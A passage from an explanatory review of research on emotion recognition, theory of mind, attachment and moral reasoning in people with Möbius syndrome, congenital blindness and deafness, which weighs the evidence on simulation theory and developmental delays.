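In the study by Vannuscorps and colleagues described earlier, the two people who recognised expressions normally did so on difficult tests. In one, an expression appeared for 150 milliseconds between two neutral pictures of the same actor. In others, participants had to recognise faint expressions, read states such as scepticism from the eyes alone, or tell real smiles from forced ones. The researchers chose tasks in which supporters of simulation had said simulation should matter.

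The other nine people failed to meet the standard, but many people who can move their faces would fail too. About 20% of ordinary people score more than 0.85 standard deviations below the average on any one test. If scores on the five tests were unrelated, only about a third of ordinary people (0.8⁵) would pass all of them. The true share would be higher because scores on such tests are usually correlated. The comparison group also consisted of highly educated young adults, who had done better than published norms on one of the tests.

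eLife published the reviewers' objections alongside the paper. The reviewers thought Vannuscorps and colleagues were attacking a straw man, because many simulation theorists say only that mimicry supports recognition. They described a version of the theory in which babies learn to connect their own movements with the expressions they see, because adults often imitate them. A baby who cannot move their face never forms this connection and has to learn to recognise expressions by sight. This is possible, since birdwatchers can distinguish thousands of species without imitating them. If this version is right, we can learn little from the two successes about people who can move their faces.

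They also questioned whether two people were enough to support the conclusion. The two successful participants had the best scores in the Möbius group on three of the five tests, so they may have been the top scorers in a group that did worse overall. One reviewer, Adrienne Wood, asked for an ordinary comparison between the groups. The researchers at first declined, because they wanted to know only whether normal recognition was possible without simulation. Wood replied that they had moved the burden of proof too far in the other direction, and the editor agreed that her request was reasonable.

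The researchers then compared the groups again, adjusting for how well each participant recognised identities and emotional voices. The groups did not differ significantly on four of the tests, and too few people with the syndrome had taken the fifth for a comparison. Only one individual was significantly worse at an expression test than at all three control tasks.

These results favour the view that visual and cognitive problems explain most of the group's difficulties, but they do not rule out a modest effect of paralysis. The analysis left out people who scored unusually low for their own group, and they might be the ones with a real deficit. Also, 11 participants are too few to detect a small difference.

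The researchers' reply to the straw-man objection is stronger. They quoted several theorists who had said that simulation is essential for some judgements, or that disrupting it impairs recognition. They also complained that supporters of simulation cite low scores from people with paralysis as evidence for the theory, but attribute normal scores to some unspecified way of compensating. No result from Möbius syndrome could then count against the theory. The reviewers partly answer this complaint with their account of how babies learn, because they specify when people should develop an alternative to simulation. But they still need separate evidence that people with mobile faces rely on simulation.

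### More sensitive tests

Many of the earlier tests asked people to name clear expressions, so someone who needs a stronger frown than most people to notice it could still get nearly full marks. Two studies from 2023 looked for this kind of difference.

*Inability to move one's face dampens facial expression perception* (2023) compared how strong an expression had to be before people with Möbius syndrome and matched controls detected it, using still and moving expressions of the face and body. People with the syndrome were less sensitive to emotion in faces. According to a later review by Shruti Japee, one of the researchers, they needed stronger expressions to detect happiness and fear, and were also worse at perceiving facial movement (*On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception*, 2024). But she reports that they performed normally when judging emotion from bodies,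 perceiving body movement or matching the identities of faces.

This pattern is harder to attribute to poor eyesight, which should affect the reading of bodies as well as faces. It is some of the best evidence that moving one's own face helps in reading other people's expressions. Another possible explanation is that people smile less at someone who does not smile back, so a child with a still face may see fewer expressions than other children. This could make them less sensitive to expressions even if their own movements played no part in recognition. It would not affect how well they read bodies, and they would still have plenty of chances to learn to recognize people.

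De Stefani and Sessa (2023), in *Sensitivity to Basic Emotional Expressions and the Emotion Perception Space*, compared how 11 people with the syndrome and 33 without it rated the intensity of emotional expressions. The Möbius group rated sadness, fear, anger and disgust as less intense than the other group did, and tended to confuse these emotions with anger and surprise. Most people in the Möbius group showed the tendency individually, so a few very low scores do not explain the result.

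People born without pain gave similarly low ratings to other people's accidents. In both cases, people may perceive less or use the scale differently. The detection tests avoid this uncertainty because each answer is right or wrong. Together, the two studies suggest that people with Möbius syndrome can usually tell what a clear expression means, but may miss or underestimate a faint one.

Tasselli compared people born with facial paralysis with people who acquired it later. Those born with it made more mistakes and saw emotions as less intense. Both groups had trouble moving their faces when tested, so the result suggests that early experience matters more than current mimicry. But Möbius syndrome often involves eye problems that facial paralysis acquired in adulthood usually does not, and these could also explain the difference.

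According to Japee's review, *Testing EEG functional connectivity between sensorimotor and face processing visual regions* found reduced communication between movement areas and visual face areas in recordings of brain activity from people with the syndrome. This suggests the usual connections may be weaker, which is consistent with the alternative pathway Sessa and colleagues proposed. But someone who has never moved their face has less activity to coordinate between these areas, so weaker connections do not show that recognition normally depends on them.

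### Is mimicry necessary, or does it help?

The studies disagree partly because their tests varied greatly in difficulty and their participants had different eye problems and amounts of facial movement. The groups were also so small that one or two people could change the average. When seven of the studies are pooled, leaving out the two from 2023, people with Möbius syndrome score 0.38 standard deviations below comparison participants (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.64). An average person with the syndrome would score better than about 35% of the comparison group. People with the syndrome scored lower on average in all seven studies, including Bogart and Matsumoto's and Vannuscorps's, so a small average deficit is probably real.

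The cause of the deficit is much less certain. If a lack of mimicry were responsible, people who can move their faces more should recognise expressions better. Bogart and Matsumoto found no such relationship, although they relied on what participants said about their own expressions. One of Vannuscorps's two successful participants was among the most severely paralysed in the group. This participant also could not move their eyes from side to side, so this common eye problem does not necessarily prevent normal recognition.

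Vision is more clearly linked to the results. In Vannuscorps and colleagues' study, people who did badly on three of the expression tests also tended to do badly on a test of perceiving shapes and patterns, which involved no emotion. But vision is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the results with bodies in the 2023 study were normal.

Studies of people without Möbius syndrome provide some independent evidence that facial movement helps people recognise expressions. In *Inducing a Concurrent Motor Load Reduces Categorization Precision for Facial Expressions*, healthy adults became less precise at distinguishing similar smiles when they had to make another movement at the same time. Japee cites other studies in which people with temporary paralysis of one side of the face were slower to recognise expressions, but not identities. Vannuscorps and colleagues object that movement areas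 of the brain are connected to visual areas for other purposes, such as guiding one's own body. Interfering with the movement areas could therefore disturb the visual areas even if people do not normally recognise expressions by simulating them.

Simulation theorists still cite the syndrome as evidence for their view. Woloszyn, Hohol and Winkielman (2026) count it among the main evidence that copying a smile makes recognising it quick and accurate. The small average deficit is compatible with that claim, which is weaker than the claim that people need mimicry to recognise emotions.

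Surgery could provide a better test. Surgeons can give some people with the syndrome a smile by transplanting a muscle, often from the thigh, into the cheek and connecting it to a working nerve. The operation doesn't always succeed. MB2, for example, had a muscle from his back moved to his face and gained no useful movement. When it works, researchers can compare the same person before and after, so differences between people in eye problems or upbringing can't explain the result. If people became better at detecting smiles but not frowns, and improved more than people who took the tests twice without surgery, that would be good evidence that facial movement helps in recognizing expressions. A lack of improvement would be less informative, since the period when movement helps with learning might have ended in infancy.

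### How others respond to a still face

People with Möbius syndrome may read other people's faces more easily than others read theirs. Observers tend to form inaccurate and unfavourable first impressions of people with facial paralysis, and sometimes think they are unfriendly or unintelligent. Adolescents with the syndrome have described prejudice, bullying and a lack of confidence.

Observers could pay more attention to expressiveness outside the face. An online experiment with 466 people tested whether advice on doing this would help. Half received tips, and the others read medical information about facial paralysis. The tips did not make people more accurate at recognising emotions, though they did affect some of their perceptions. A few written tips may not be enough to replace a lifelong habit of looking at faces, so the result does not rule out that friends and relatives can learn.

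People with the syndrome also use tone of voice, body language and words to express what they feel, and eye contact to show confidence, according to Newswise's *People with facial paralysis more socially adjusted than previously thought*. All 11 participants in Vannuscorps's study could convey emotions through speech. A child can learn to say "I'm really pleased" in a delighted voice, but a baby can share feelings only by crying, cooing and moving its body.

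#### Friendship and mental health

*A Systematic Review of the Psychosocial Adjustment of Children and Adolescents* searched for research on children with any facial palsy and found five eligible studies, all of Möbius syndrome. The studies often reported social difficulties, but their findings on anxiety, behaviour and quality of life varied more. In one study, children with the syndrome reported less depression than the general population and described themselves as less impulsive. *Quality of life and adjustment in children and adolescents with Moebius syndrome* (2016) surveyed 26 parents and 14 young people and also reports impairments specifically in social functioning.

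A weakness of these ratings is that social functioning depends on other people as well as on the child. A boy whose classmates avoid him will have few friends, however much he likes them. Parents who report that their son has trouble making friends may therefore be describing his classmates' behaviour more than his own.

Adults seem to do fairly well. In *Living With Moebius Syndrome*, Bogart and Matsumoto (2010) compared 37 adults who had the syndrome with a control group. The volunteers were probably the same as in their recognition study. Those with the syndrome were no more anxious or depressed than the controls and about as satisfied with their lives, but they had lower social competence. Newswise attributes this to other people's misinterpretations. That is plausible, but Bogart and Matsumoto do not seem to have tested it. Isolated or unhappy people may have been less likely to volunteer.

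The results are more encouraging than those for adults with facial palsy from all causes, who report more distress and a poorer quality of life than the general population. Many of them lost an expressive face that they and their friends were used to. Somebody who has never had one does not have to grieve for it, and may have spent childhood learning other ways to communicate.

#### Autism

Some early studies found high rates of autism in people with Möbius syndrome, which might suggest that children need facial movement for ordinary social development. But Briegel (2009), in *Autism spectrum disorders in children*, argued that some of these studies had methodological problems, and that at least two included too many people with intellectual disability. To get a more representative sample, Briegel invited the caregivers of all known German children aged 6 to 17 with the syndrome to complete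 a screening questionnaire. Larger studies with validated measures, including this one, have not found an increased rate.

A still face can also make a child seem autistic. Autism assessors often check whether a child smiles back at people and shows a normal range of expressions. A child with Möbius syndrome does neither, however sociable they are. Limited eye movement can look like a lack of interest in eye contact. An assessor therefore has to consider whether the child wants to respond but cannot.

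### Concern for others

None of these studies directly measured concern for others, attachment or moral judgement. The closest evidence comes from De Stefani and colleagues, who measured heart rate and found less respiratory sinus arrhythmia at rest in the children with Möbius syndrome. They cite earlier research in which children with more of it showed more concern or helped more. But that correlation was found in other children, and it is a poor reason to conclude that a particular child with a still face cares less.

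The recognition studies are only slightly more useful. If a girl with the syndrome needs a stronger expression to notice that her friend is sad, she may sometimes fail to comfort her. She might comfort her at once if her friend's voice trembled or somebody told her what had happened. Her mistake would be about how her friend felt, like that of people born without pain who underestimate the pain of an accident.

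The studies show that children with Möbius syndrome often have social difficulties, but don't show that they care less about having friends. This is also relevant to theories in which children learn to value people because people reward them. If smiles were the most important reward, children who received fewer of them might become less interested in company. Children with Möbius syndrome can still learn from other rewards, such as touch, conversation and play.

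First-person accounts could help show how people with the syndrome experience other people's feelings. Jonathan Cole, a neurophysiologist who worked on both Calder's and Bate's studies, considers such accounts essential. He writes in *Moebius Syndrome and Face Equality* that he wrote a book about the condition, *The Invisible Smile*, with Henrietta Spalding, who has it. Personal accounts can describe feelings that an observer would never see, though they cannot establish how common an experience is.

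Researchers will need to adapt the usual tests of concern for young children with Möbius syndrome. In a common test, an adult pretends to be hurt and observers record how the child reacts. A worried expression often counts as a sign of concern, so a child with Möbius syndrome would score lower for being unable to make one. A fairer test would record only whether the child came over, asked what was wrong, offered a toy or fetched help.

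## Congenital blindness: attachment, understanding other minds and moral reasoning

Unlike a baby with Möbius syndrome, a blind baby can smile, but she never sees anyone smile back. Sighted babies spend much of their first few months looking at faces, and often hold a parent's gaze. Towards the end of their first year, they start to follow other people's eyes and to check that someone else is looking at the same thing as they are. Psychologists call this joint attention. If a dog runs up and a girl sees her father look at it and grin, she can tell that the dog has pleased him.

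The psychologist Peter Hobson, who has studied blind and autistic children, thinks exchanges like this help children discover that other people have minds. According to *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, he argues that joint attention lets a child understand another person's attitude to an object. If the girl is frightened of the dog and her father likes it, she can learn that two people may feel differently about the same thing. If he is right, blindness should slow a child's understanding of other people even if she enjoys their company as much as any other child.

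Parents can still share experiences with a blind baby, but Yang and colleagues point out that they have to use touch, sound and smell. For example, a father can guide his daughter's hand to the dog's fur and laugh. This works only for things within reach or earshot, and he has to arrange it, whereas a sighted child can glance at his face whenever she likes.

### How blind babies become attached

Selma Fraiberg, an American psychoanalyst, made the best-known observations of blind babies in the 1960s and 1970s. She and her colleagues regularly visited ten babies who were blind from birth and had no other known impairment. The babies began to smile at their parents' voices at about the age when sighted babies begin to smile at faces. But even at two or three months, when sighted babies reliably smile at a face, the blind babies did not always smile at a voice. They smiled more reliably when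 they were bounced, tickled or nuzzled.

As they grew older, the babies came to prefer their parents to other people. They explored their parents' faces with their fingers and turned to them for comfort, and they often stiffened or cried when a stranger picked them up.

Fraiberg found that parents could easily misread a blind baby, who did not look at them and smiled less often than they expected. The baby might also go quiet and still to listen, which could look like boredom. Her hands often revealed more than her face, so Fraiberg's team taught parents to watch them. For example, she might search for a lost toy with her fingers while her face stayed blank.

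This help makes it harder to generalise from the results. They show that a child can become attached to people without ever seeing them, but not how often this happens when a blind child has other impairments or when the parents have no help. Fraiberg also relied on her team's descriptions rather than a standard test of attachment.

The observations are compatible with Steven Byrnes's model, in which a voice or a touch can activate innate social drives, and with the allostasis account, in which babies come to value the people who feed and comfort them. A blind baby who is listening hard may keep her face still, so smiling is an uncertain measure of her interest. The babies' unreliable smiles therefore may not mean that a voice is a weaker trigger than a face.

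### Expressions that blind people have never seen

Blind people make many of the same facial expressions as sighted people. Domenici, Collignon and Lettieri (2025), in *Affect in the dark*, reviewed 82 studies of how blind people express emotions and understand others. In one of the most important, Matsumoto and Willingham photographed blind and sighted judo athletes after they won or lost a match at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games, and recorded which facial muscles each was using. The two groups made similar expressions when they felt the same emotions. The only differences were eye and brow movements that are common in blind people and unrelated to emotion.

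Winning or losing an Olympic medal produces stronger and more genuine emotions than a laboratory can. The result is good evidence that people do not need to see these expressions to make them. It fits the idea that genes specify much of the link between emotions and facial expressions, although blind athletes may also have learned from many years of people telling them to smile.

Blind people have more trouble making an expression on request. Sighted judges often cannot tell which emotion a blind person is posing, and Domenici and colleagues suggest that seeing faces helps people learn to control their own. In *Production of basic emotions by children with congenital blindness*, Roch-Levecq (2006) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted children aged 4 to 12 to pose emotions and gave them false-belief tasks. The blind children did worse at both.

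Roch-Levecq suspects that both difficulties arise because a blind baby never sees her parents copy her expressions. But the same children could score low on both measures for different reasons. Posing a frightened face is an unfamiliar task for a child who has never seen one, so she may fail at it even if she understands fear.

#### Hearing a smile

Blind people can also respond to an expression without seeing it. Smiling changes the shape of the mouth and therefore the sound of the voice. In an experiment described by Domenici and colleagues, Arias and colleagues altered recorded sentences so that the speaker seemed to be smiling or not. Congenitally blind listeners detected the smiles about as accurately as sighted listeners did, and their facial muscles responded similarly.

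People can therefore mimic a smile that they have only ever heard. This is hard to reconcile with the version of simulation theory that Vannuscorps's reviewers favoured, in which babies learn to mimic by watching adults copy them. A defender could reply that a blind baby learns to connect the sound with the movement by hearing herself laugh while feeling her face move. In either case, a twitch in the cheek does not show that the listeners shared the speaker's happiness.

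Results on recognising emotion from tone of voice are much less consistent. Blind children have often scored lower than sighted children. In one study, they did worse only when they had to ignore the meaning of the words, so they may have been paying more attention to what people said. Among adults, one team found that blind people were worse than sighted people at recognising anger and fear in voices, while another found that they recognised both emotions faster and more accurately. Blind adults recognise facial expressions by touch about as well as sighted adults do, but people seldom let others feel their faces while they are upset.

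### Sand in the teapot

Studies of false belief suggested a much more serious difficulty. In three of the early studies, about half the blind children passed at an average age of roughly eight and a half, while most sighted children pass years earlier. The researchers attributed this to the lack of eye contact and joint attention rather than to lower intelligence.

Brambring and Asbrock also blamed the tasks. In one task, a child picks up a teapot, starts to pour and finds that sand comes out. The researcher then asks what the child had expected to come out, and what a friend would expect. A child who understands false beliefs should answer both questions with "tea" or something similar.

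This assumes that the child is sure what teapots contain. A blind child may recognize a teapot by its shape but have learned mostly from other people what goes into it. In a small survey of parents of children aged about six to nine, nine out of ten parents of sighted children said their child could pour from a large container, compared with two out of ten parents of blind children. A blind child who pours out sand might therefore conclude that teapots sometimes contain sand and that nobody had mentioned it.

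In the original teapot study, 42% of the blind children claimed they had expected sand before they poured. Brambring and Asbrock take this as a sign that the children were unsure about teapots. The evidence is ambiguous, because sighted three-year-olds also tend to claim they knew the surprising answer all along, and psychologists usually interpret that as a failure to understand false belief.

#### Toothbrushes, songs and cotton wool

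Brambring and Asbrock gave the children nine false-belief tasks, eight of them designed to be fair to blind children. Some used everyday objects. For example, a child felt the head of a toothbrush, said what must be at the other end, and then discovered a spoon. Others used sounds, such as a well-known song that suddenly turned into another.

Some tasks created the expectation on the spot, so that no child would have an advantage from past experience. In one, the child opened a row of compartments and felt rough, smooth, rough, smooth and rough surfaces in turn. The child predicted that the last compartment would be smooth, but it contained cotton wool. The researcher then asked what a friend would expect to find there. Sighted children wore blindfolds for the touch tasks.

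To pass, children had to answer the question about the other person correctly on at least seven of the nine tasks. None of the 14 blind children aged four or five passed, but nine of the 13 blind six-year-olds and all 18 blind children aged seven or over did. All the sighted children aged five and a half or over passed. The 19-month delay mentioned earlier is based on these results.

The 19-month delay is only a rough estimate. Brambring and Asbrock calculated the average age at which each group passed from the ages of six children in that group, three who were among the earliest to pass and three who were among the last. Blindfolds also made the tasks harder for sighted children, which may have made the delay look shorter. The blind children were 26 months behind the age at which sighted children usually pass the standard tasks, which is still far less than the four to seven years in earlier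 reports.

It is less clear whether fairer tasks explain the improvement. Brambring and Asbrock had expected blind children to find the older, more visual tasks harder than those based on touch or sound, but the children generally did not. One possible reason is that the teapot and similar tasks came late in the session, when the children had learned what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Another is that these children were more advanced than those in earlier studies, because Brambring and Asbrock had excluded children with low memory or language scores. They think this explanation less likely, since most earlier researchers had also tested children of at least average intelligence.

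### Remaining sight and vocabulary

Some later studies found no delay. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* compared 24 visually impaired children aged 6 to 13 with 24 sighted children of similar age and verbal intelligence. The children heard stories that tested their understanding of second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what somebody else believes. For example, a boy may wrongly think that his sister does not know where the ice-cream van has gone. The visually impaired children scored 3.1 out of 6 on average and the sighted children 2.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups explained jokes, sarcasm and white lies equally well.

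This is encouraging, since understanding a white lie means realising that someone is hiding the truth to spare another person's feelings. But 21 of the 24 children had some useful sight. They may have seen their parents' faces from close up, so the study provides little evidence about children who have never seen a face.

Yang and colleagues separated totally blind children, who had at most been able to tell light from dark, from legally blind children, who could see somewhat more. The table shows average scores for children aged seven to ten.

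| Group | Children | Vocabulary score | First-order false belief (out of 4) | Second-order false belief (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 60 | 51.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Legally blind | 33 | 34.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Totally blind | 23 | 33.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The totally blind children did significantly worse than the legally blind children on the first-order tasks, though the two groups had similar vocabularies. This suggests that even a little sight helps. On the second-order tasks, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

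Blind children with good vocabularies did about as well as sighted children. Yang and colleagues conclude that language compensates for the lack of sight, and they recommend talking to blind children about thoughts and feelings and reading literature with them. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Nearly all the sighted children got full marks, so vocabulary could hardly affect their scores. The study shows that blind children who know more words also do better on false-belief tasks, perhaps because they are more able in general or because their parents talk to them more. It is also hard to tell how much of the delay comes from blindness itself, because the groups differed greatly in vocabulary and the blind children attended special schools, while the sighted children went to a mainstream school or a preschool.

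Yang and colleagues tested older children with stories about a faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. The child has to notice the mistake and understand that the speaker did not intend it. Teenagers need this kind of social knowledge more than the kind tested by a question about a hidden marble. Scores rose with age among the 166 visually impaired participants, but no sighted children took the test, so the results don't show whether blind teenagers catch up with sighted ones.

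### Blind children and autism

Hobson and his colleagues saw late success on false-belief tasks as one of several ways in which blind children can resemble autistic children. Many blind children repeat what other people say, are slow to start pretend play and make repetitive movements. Domenici and colleagues cite an estimate that autism is 30 times as common in blind people as in sighted people. In the research they review, sighted children typically understood false beliefs at a verbal age of four, visually impaired children at nearly eight, and autistic children at about nine and a half. (A child's verbal age is the age at which an average child has the same command of language.)

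Hobson thinks that autistic children miss out on early joint attention because they engage less with other people, and that blind children miss out on it because they cannot see what others are looking at. This theory would explain why two such different conditions might have similar effects.

Brambring and others think blindness explains the behaviour more simply. A blind girl who asks the same question several times may be checking who is still in the room, and repeating a phrase can keep a conversation going while she works out what it means. She may be late to pretend to pour tea because she has never seen anyone pour it. Domenici and colleagues add that blind children are often sociable and keen to join in, and usually overcome their language difficulties by school age.

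Hobson's later work supports a distinction between the two conditions. He and Lee followed up blind children who had met the criteria for autism when they were young, and found that most no longer met them as adolescents. That would be unusual for sighted autistic children. The early diagnoses may have been wrong, because an assessor looking for eye contact and pointing will find little of either in a blind child. Or the children may have had real social difficulties and overcome them once they could learn about people through conversation.

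Damage to the brain could also cause autism and blindness together. Begeer and colleagues found that only children whose blindness had neural causes were behind in theory of mind, which suggests that such damage explains much of the delay. But Yang and colleagues excluded children whose blindness resulted from premature birth, brain injury, a brain tumour or encephalitis, as well as any who showed signs of autism, and the totally blind children in their study were still behind. Begeer and colleagues may have missed a similar delay because their group with purely ocular blindness was so small. Undetected brain damage probably made the delays in older studies look longer than they were, but it is unlikely to explain all of the delay.

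Even a close resemblance to autism would not imply that blind children care less about other people, since autistic people often care about others as much as non-autistic people do.

### Thinking about what other people see

By adulthood, blind people understand other minds well enough to raise a difficulty for simulation theory, which holds that people understand an experience by reproducing it in their own minds. Suppose Maria, who was born blind, hears that her friend looked out of a window and saw her own boyfriend getting into a car with another woman. Maria can imagine the jealousy because she has felt jealous, but she has never seen anything from a window. If the theory is right, she should have only a vague idea of how her friend found out.

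Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, tested this idea by scanning the brains of 10 blind and 22 sighted adults. In the first experiment, participants listened to stories about people's beliefs and stories about physical records such as photographs. Like a belief, a photograph can be out of date, but understanding it does not require thinking about a mind. In the second experiment, the stories described people who learned something by seeing or hearing it, people with bodily sensations such as hunger, and situations without people. In one story, a character saw a love letter from her boyfriend.

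Blind and sighted participants used the same brain regions to think about beliefs. The most important was the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain above the ears. These regions responded more to beliefs than to photographs or hunger, and their response was similar in both groups when a belief came from seeing. According to MIT News' *Thinking of you*, blind participants were also as good as sighted participants at predicting how the characters would feel.

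Saxe compares this ability to our knowledge of physics. We know that an egg will break if it falls from a tenth-floor window, even if we have never dropped one. She thinks people similarly have an abstract model of how minds work and can apply it to experiences they have never had.

A simulation theorist could reasonably reply that Maria might treat seeing as a kind of hearing at a distance. She would then be simulating a similar experience of her own, and the same brain regions would be active. In *Thinking about seeing*, Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014) reanalysed the data to look for signs of this. They excluded blind participants who had had some early sight, which left nine people born blind and 13 sighted people.

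The original analysis had measured the average activity in each region, which could be the same for two stories even if they activated different groups of cells within it. Koster-Hale and colleagues therefore compared the fine pattern of activity. In sighted people, the pattern in the right temporoparietal junction differed depending on whether the character had seen or heard something. The same was true of people born blind, so their brains evidently represented seeing and hearing differently.

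This makes the reply less convincing, though nine people is a small sample and both analyses used largely the same participants. The patterns may also reflect what blind people know about seeing, such as that it works at a distance and fails in the dark, rather than an understanding of what seeing is like. But simulation theorists cannot easily accept that explanation, because it means that knowledge without first-hand experience is enough for ordinary reasoning about other people.

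The study provides less evidence about emotional sharing. The pattern in the temporoparietal junction did not distinguish characters who felt good from characters who felt bad. Blind people have also felt happy, ashamed and betrayed, so they could still simulate those feelings even if they understand sight in a more abstract way. Blindness is therefore a poor test of whether understanding suffering requires having suffered, though it is a good test of the same question about sight.

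Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo (2020), in *Social cognition in the blind brain*, combined 17 brain-imaging studies of 212 people in total, all blind from an early age. They conclude that early blindness has no critical effect on the development of the "social brain", although blind people's brain activity was more concentrated on the left side. The tasks varied widely, from listening to footsteps or voices to feeling plastic models of hands. The analysis therefore mostly concerns how blind people recognise human beings and their actions, and only a little of it concerns how they understand other people's thoughts.

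Stories read aloud to people in a scanner also contain all the information the listener needs. In conversation, people roll their eyes, look at the clock or blush, and they often leave the important part unsaid. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* accepts that blind people have the mental capacity to recognise other people's thoughts and feelings, but notes that conversation may not give them enough information to do so as successfully as sighted people.

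### The same regions in childhood

Even if blind adults think about minds much as sighted adults do, they might have developed this ability more slowly. In *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023) looked for evidence of this in 17 blind and 114 sighted children aged 4 to 17. All the blind children had conditions of the eye or optic nerve, and none had a known cognitive or neurological disability.

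Twelve of the blind children and 21 of the sighted children, aged 4 to 11, also took a test outside the scanner. They listened to 20 short stories and answered questions about what the characters wanted, believed and felt, whether they were lying and whether they deserved blame. The blind children got 70% of the answers right and the sighted children 80%. The difference was barely significant after adjusting for age, and stopped being significant when the researchers included sighted children who were slightly too old or too young. The groups did not differ significantly on the false-belief questions alone. They also did not differ on questions about what a character could see, where a lack of first-hand experience should have mattered most.

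Parents also rated their children's social understanding. Blind children scored 3.42 on average and sighted children 3.65, a difference that could be due to chance. Richardson and colleagues suggest that any difference in test scores may be too small for parents to notice in daily life. Parents of blind children might also judge them more generously.

In the scanner, the children heard stories about people's thoughts, about their appearance and relationships, and about objects. In sighted children, the theory-of-mind regions responded most to thoughts and least to objects. The blind children's responses were weaker and did not differ significantly between the three kinds of story. But when the researchers located the most responsive spots in each child's brain separately, these were about as selective for thoughts in blind children as in sighted ones. Richardson and colleagues conclude that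 the regions work similarly in blind children but respond less strongly, and that the difference probably disappears later in childhood.

Something other than delayed understanding could have weakened the blind children's responses. They were less accurate at a simple task that checked whether they were following the stories, so they may have been paying less attention. Sighted children who wore blindfolds also had weaker responses than sighted children who didn't, though stronger than those of the blind children. Nobody has scanned the same blind children again as adults, so the idea that they catch up comes from comparing them with different people, who may have had a different upbringing and schooling.

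Evidence from tests and brain scans supports the same conclusion. Totally blind children seem to understand false beliefs a year or two late, but they can do the usual tasks by about age 11. Blind adults reason about beliefs in stories as well as anyone else. Sight therefore seems normally to help children develop this understanding sooner. Deaf children who lack early access to sign language face a longer delay than most blind children.

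### Judging right and wrong

*Moral and cognitive reasoning features in congenitally blind children* (Markoulis, 1988) is a rare study of moral reasoning in blind children. Markoulis compared blind children aged 6 to 12 with sighted children of the same age and social background, using the theory of the psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget thought that young children see rules as fixed and judge an act by the damage it does, and later come to care about intentions and fairness. For example, a young child may say that a boy who breaks fifteen cups by accident is naughtier than a boy who breaks one while stealing jam.

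Blind children's moral reasoning developed more slowly overall, but they kept pace with sighted children in weighing retributive justice (punishment and reward) against distributive justice (how to share things out). Piaget studied this conflict by telling children about a mother who gives a bigger piece of cake to her obedient daughter than to her disobedient one. Younger children tend to approve because they think the obedient girl deserves more, while older children more often say that both girls should get the same.

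It makes sense that blindness would not delay this kind of judgement. A blind child has often been punished or given a smaller piece of cake than her brother, and adults tend to explain such decisions aloud. Judgements about intentions may be harder for her. When a boy knocks over a tower of bricks, a sighted child can see whether he tripped or kicked it. A blind child hears only the crash and has to rely on what others say happened, which may not be true.

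Late understanding of false beliefs could have a similar effect. Suppose a girl throws away her friend's drawing because she thinks it is scrap paper. A child who does not yet understand that the girl was mistaken may think she was being cruel. Blind children might therefore keep blaming people for innocent mistakes a year or two longer than sighted children. Richardson and colleagues' test included questions about blame, but they report only the overall score and the results for beliefs and the senses.

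Markoulis also compared moral development with cognitive development, which was slower in the blind children too. The two seemed to influence each other in sighted children, but in blind children the influence ran mainly from cognitive ability to moral reasoning. This suggests that a blind child who reasons about morality like a younger child may simply be behind in reasoning, and it gives no reason to think that she cares less about being fair. But the study is nearly forty years old, and researchers then often did not separate children who were only blind from those who also had brain damage. Blind children today might also do better because of better teaching and technology.

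### Caring about people one cannot see

Knowing that two sisters should get equal pieces of cake is different from caring when one gets none. Domenici and colleagues found 36 studies of theory of mind in blind people, 24 of facial expression and 22 of emotion perception, but describe research on blind people's empathy as "negligible". The few studies they cite suggest that blind adults have adequate empathy. Their listed search terms include theory of mind, emotion and interoception but not helping, morality or attachment, so they may have missed relevant studies.

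Some of the cited studies give indirect evidence about emotional sharing in blind people. When blind people listened to personal stories, they rated the emotions in them as more intense than sighted people did. People born without pain and people with Möbius syndrome, by contrast, tended to rate other people's feelings as less intense. The spoken stories may have suited blind listeners, who have spent their lives paying close attention to voices, or blind people may just use the rating scale differently. In another study, blind people counted their own heartbeats more accurately than sighted people did, without feeling for a pulse. If we share feelings through our own bodily reactions, as some theories hold, this might give blind people an advantage in sharing emotions.

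Neither result shows how a blind person behaves when someone needs help. A sighted boy may notice his sister staring at her plate and ask what is wrong. His blind brother may not know anything is wrong until she speaks or cries. If an observer counted how often each boy comforted her, the blind boy would probably score lower, even if he was just as quick to comfort her once he knew.

Missing other people's silent distress might also affect what blind children come to care about. In Byrnes's model, people learn to want to help through repeated experiences of other people's suffering and relief, and a blind child would have fewer of these. But the experiences she does have may be more vivid, because they involve a voice close by or a hand in hers. Fraiberg's babies turned to particular people for comfort, which shows that they valued those people. Little is known about how early blind children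 begin to offer comfort in return, or whether they offer it as readily to strangers as to their families.

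## Deafness and deafblindness: the part played by language

A blind child can follow most of what her family says, whereas a deaf child in a hearing family can see people smile and quarrel at the dinner table but may have little idea why. Unless her family signs, the deaf child misses both the sound of people and their conversation, so either loss could explain a late understanding of other minds.

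Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, report that 90 to 96% of deaf children have hearing parents, who usually know no sign language when the child is born. Most of the others have deaf parents who sign with them from birth, so they can ask questions and argue as early as hearing children do. These children should develop theory of mind on time if missing conversation causes the delay seen in other deaf children, and late if deafness itself causes it.

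### Signing from birth and signing late

Woolfe, Want and Siegal (2002), in *Signposts to Development*, recruited 60 deaf children aged four to eight in Britain. Twenty were native signers, who had grown up with a deaf relative who signed, and the other forty were late signers, who had learned to sign mainly outside the family. A deaf researcher tested them all in British Sign Language.

The tasks used pictures so that children would not fail just because they signed poorly. In one, a boy is fishing and reeds hide the end of his line. The child lifts a flap and finds that the boy has hooked an old boot. The child then chooses one of four pictures to put in the boy's thought bubble. The right answer is a fish, because the boy has not seen the boot. Each child did two false-belief tasks. The researchers left out nine deaf children who could not complete the language or reasoning tests.

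| Group | Children | Average age | False-belief score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native signers | 19 | 5 years 11 months | 1.42 |
| Late signers | 32 | 6 years 10 months | 0.34 |
| Hearing four-year-olds | 20 | 4 years 4 months | 1.30 |
| Hearing three-year-olds | 20 | 3 years 7 months | 0.35 |

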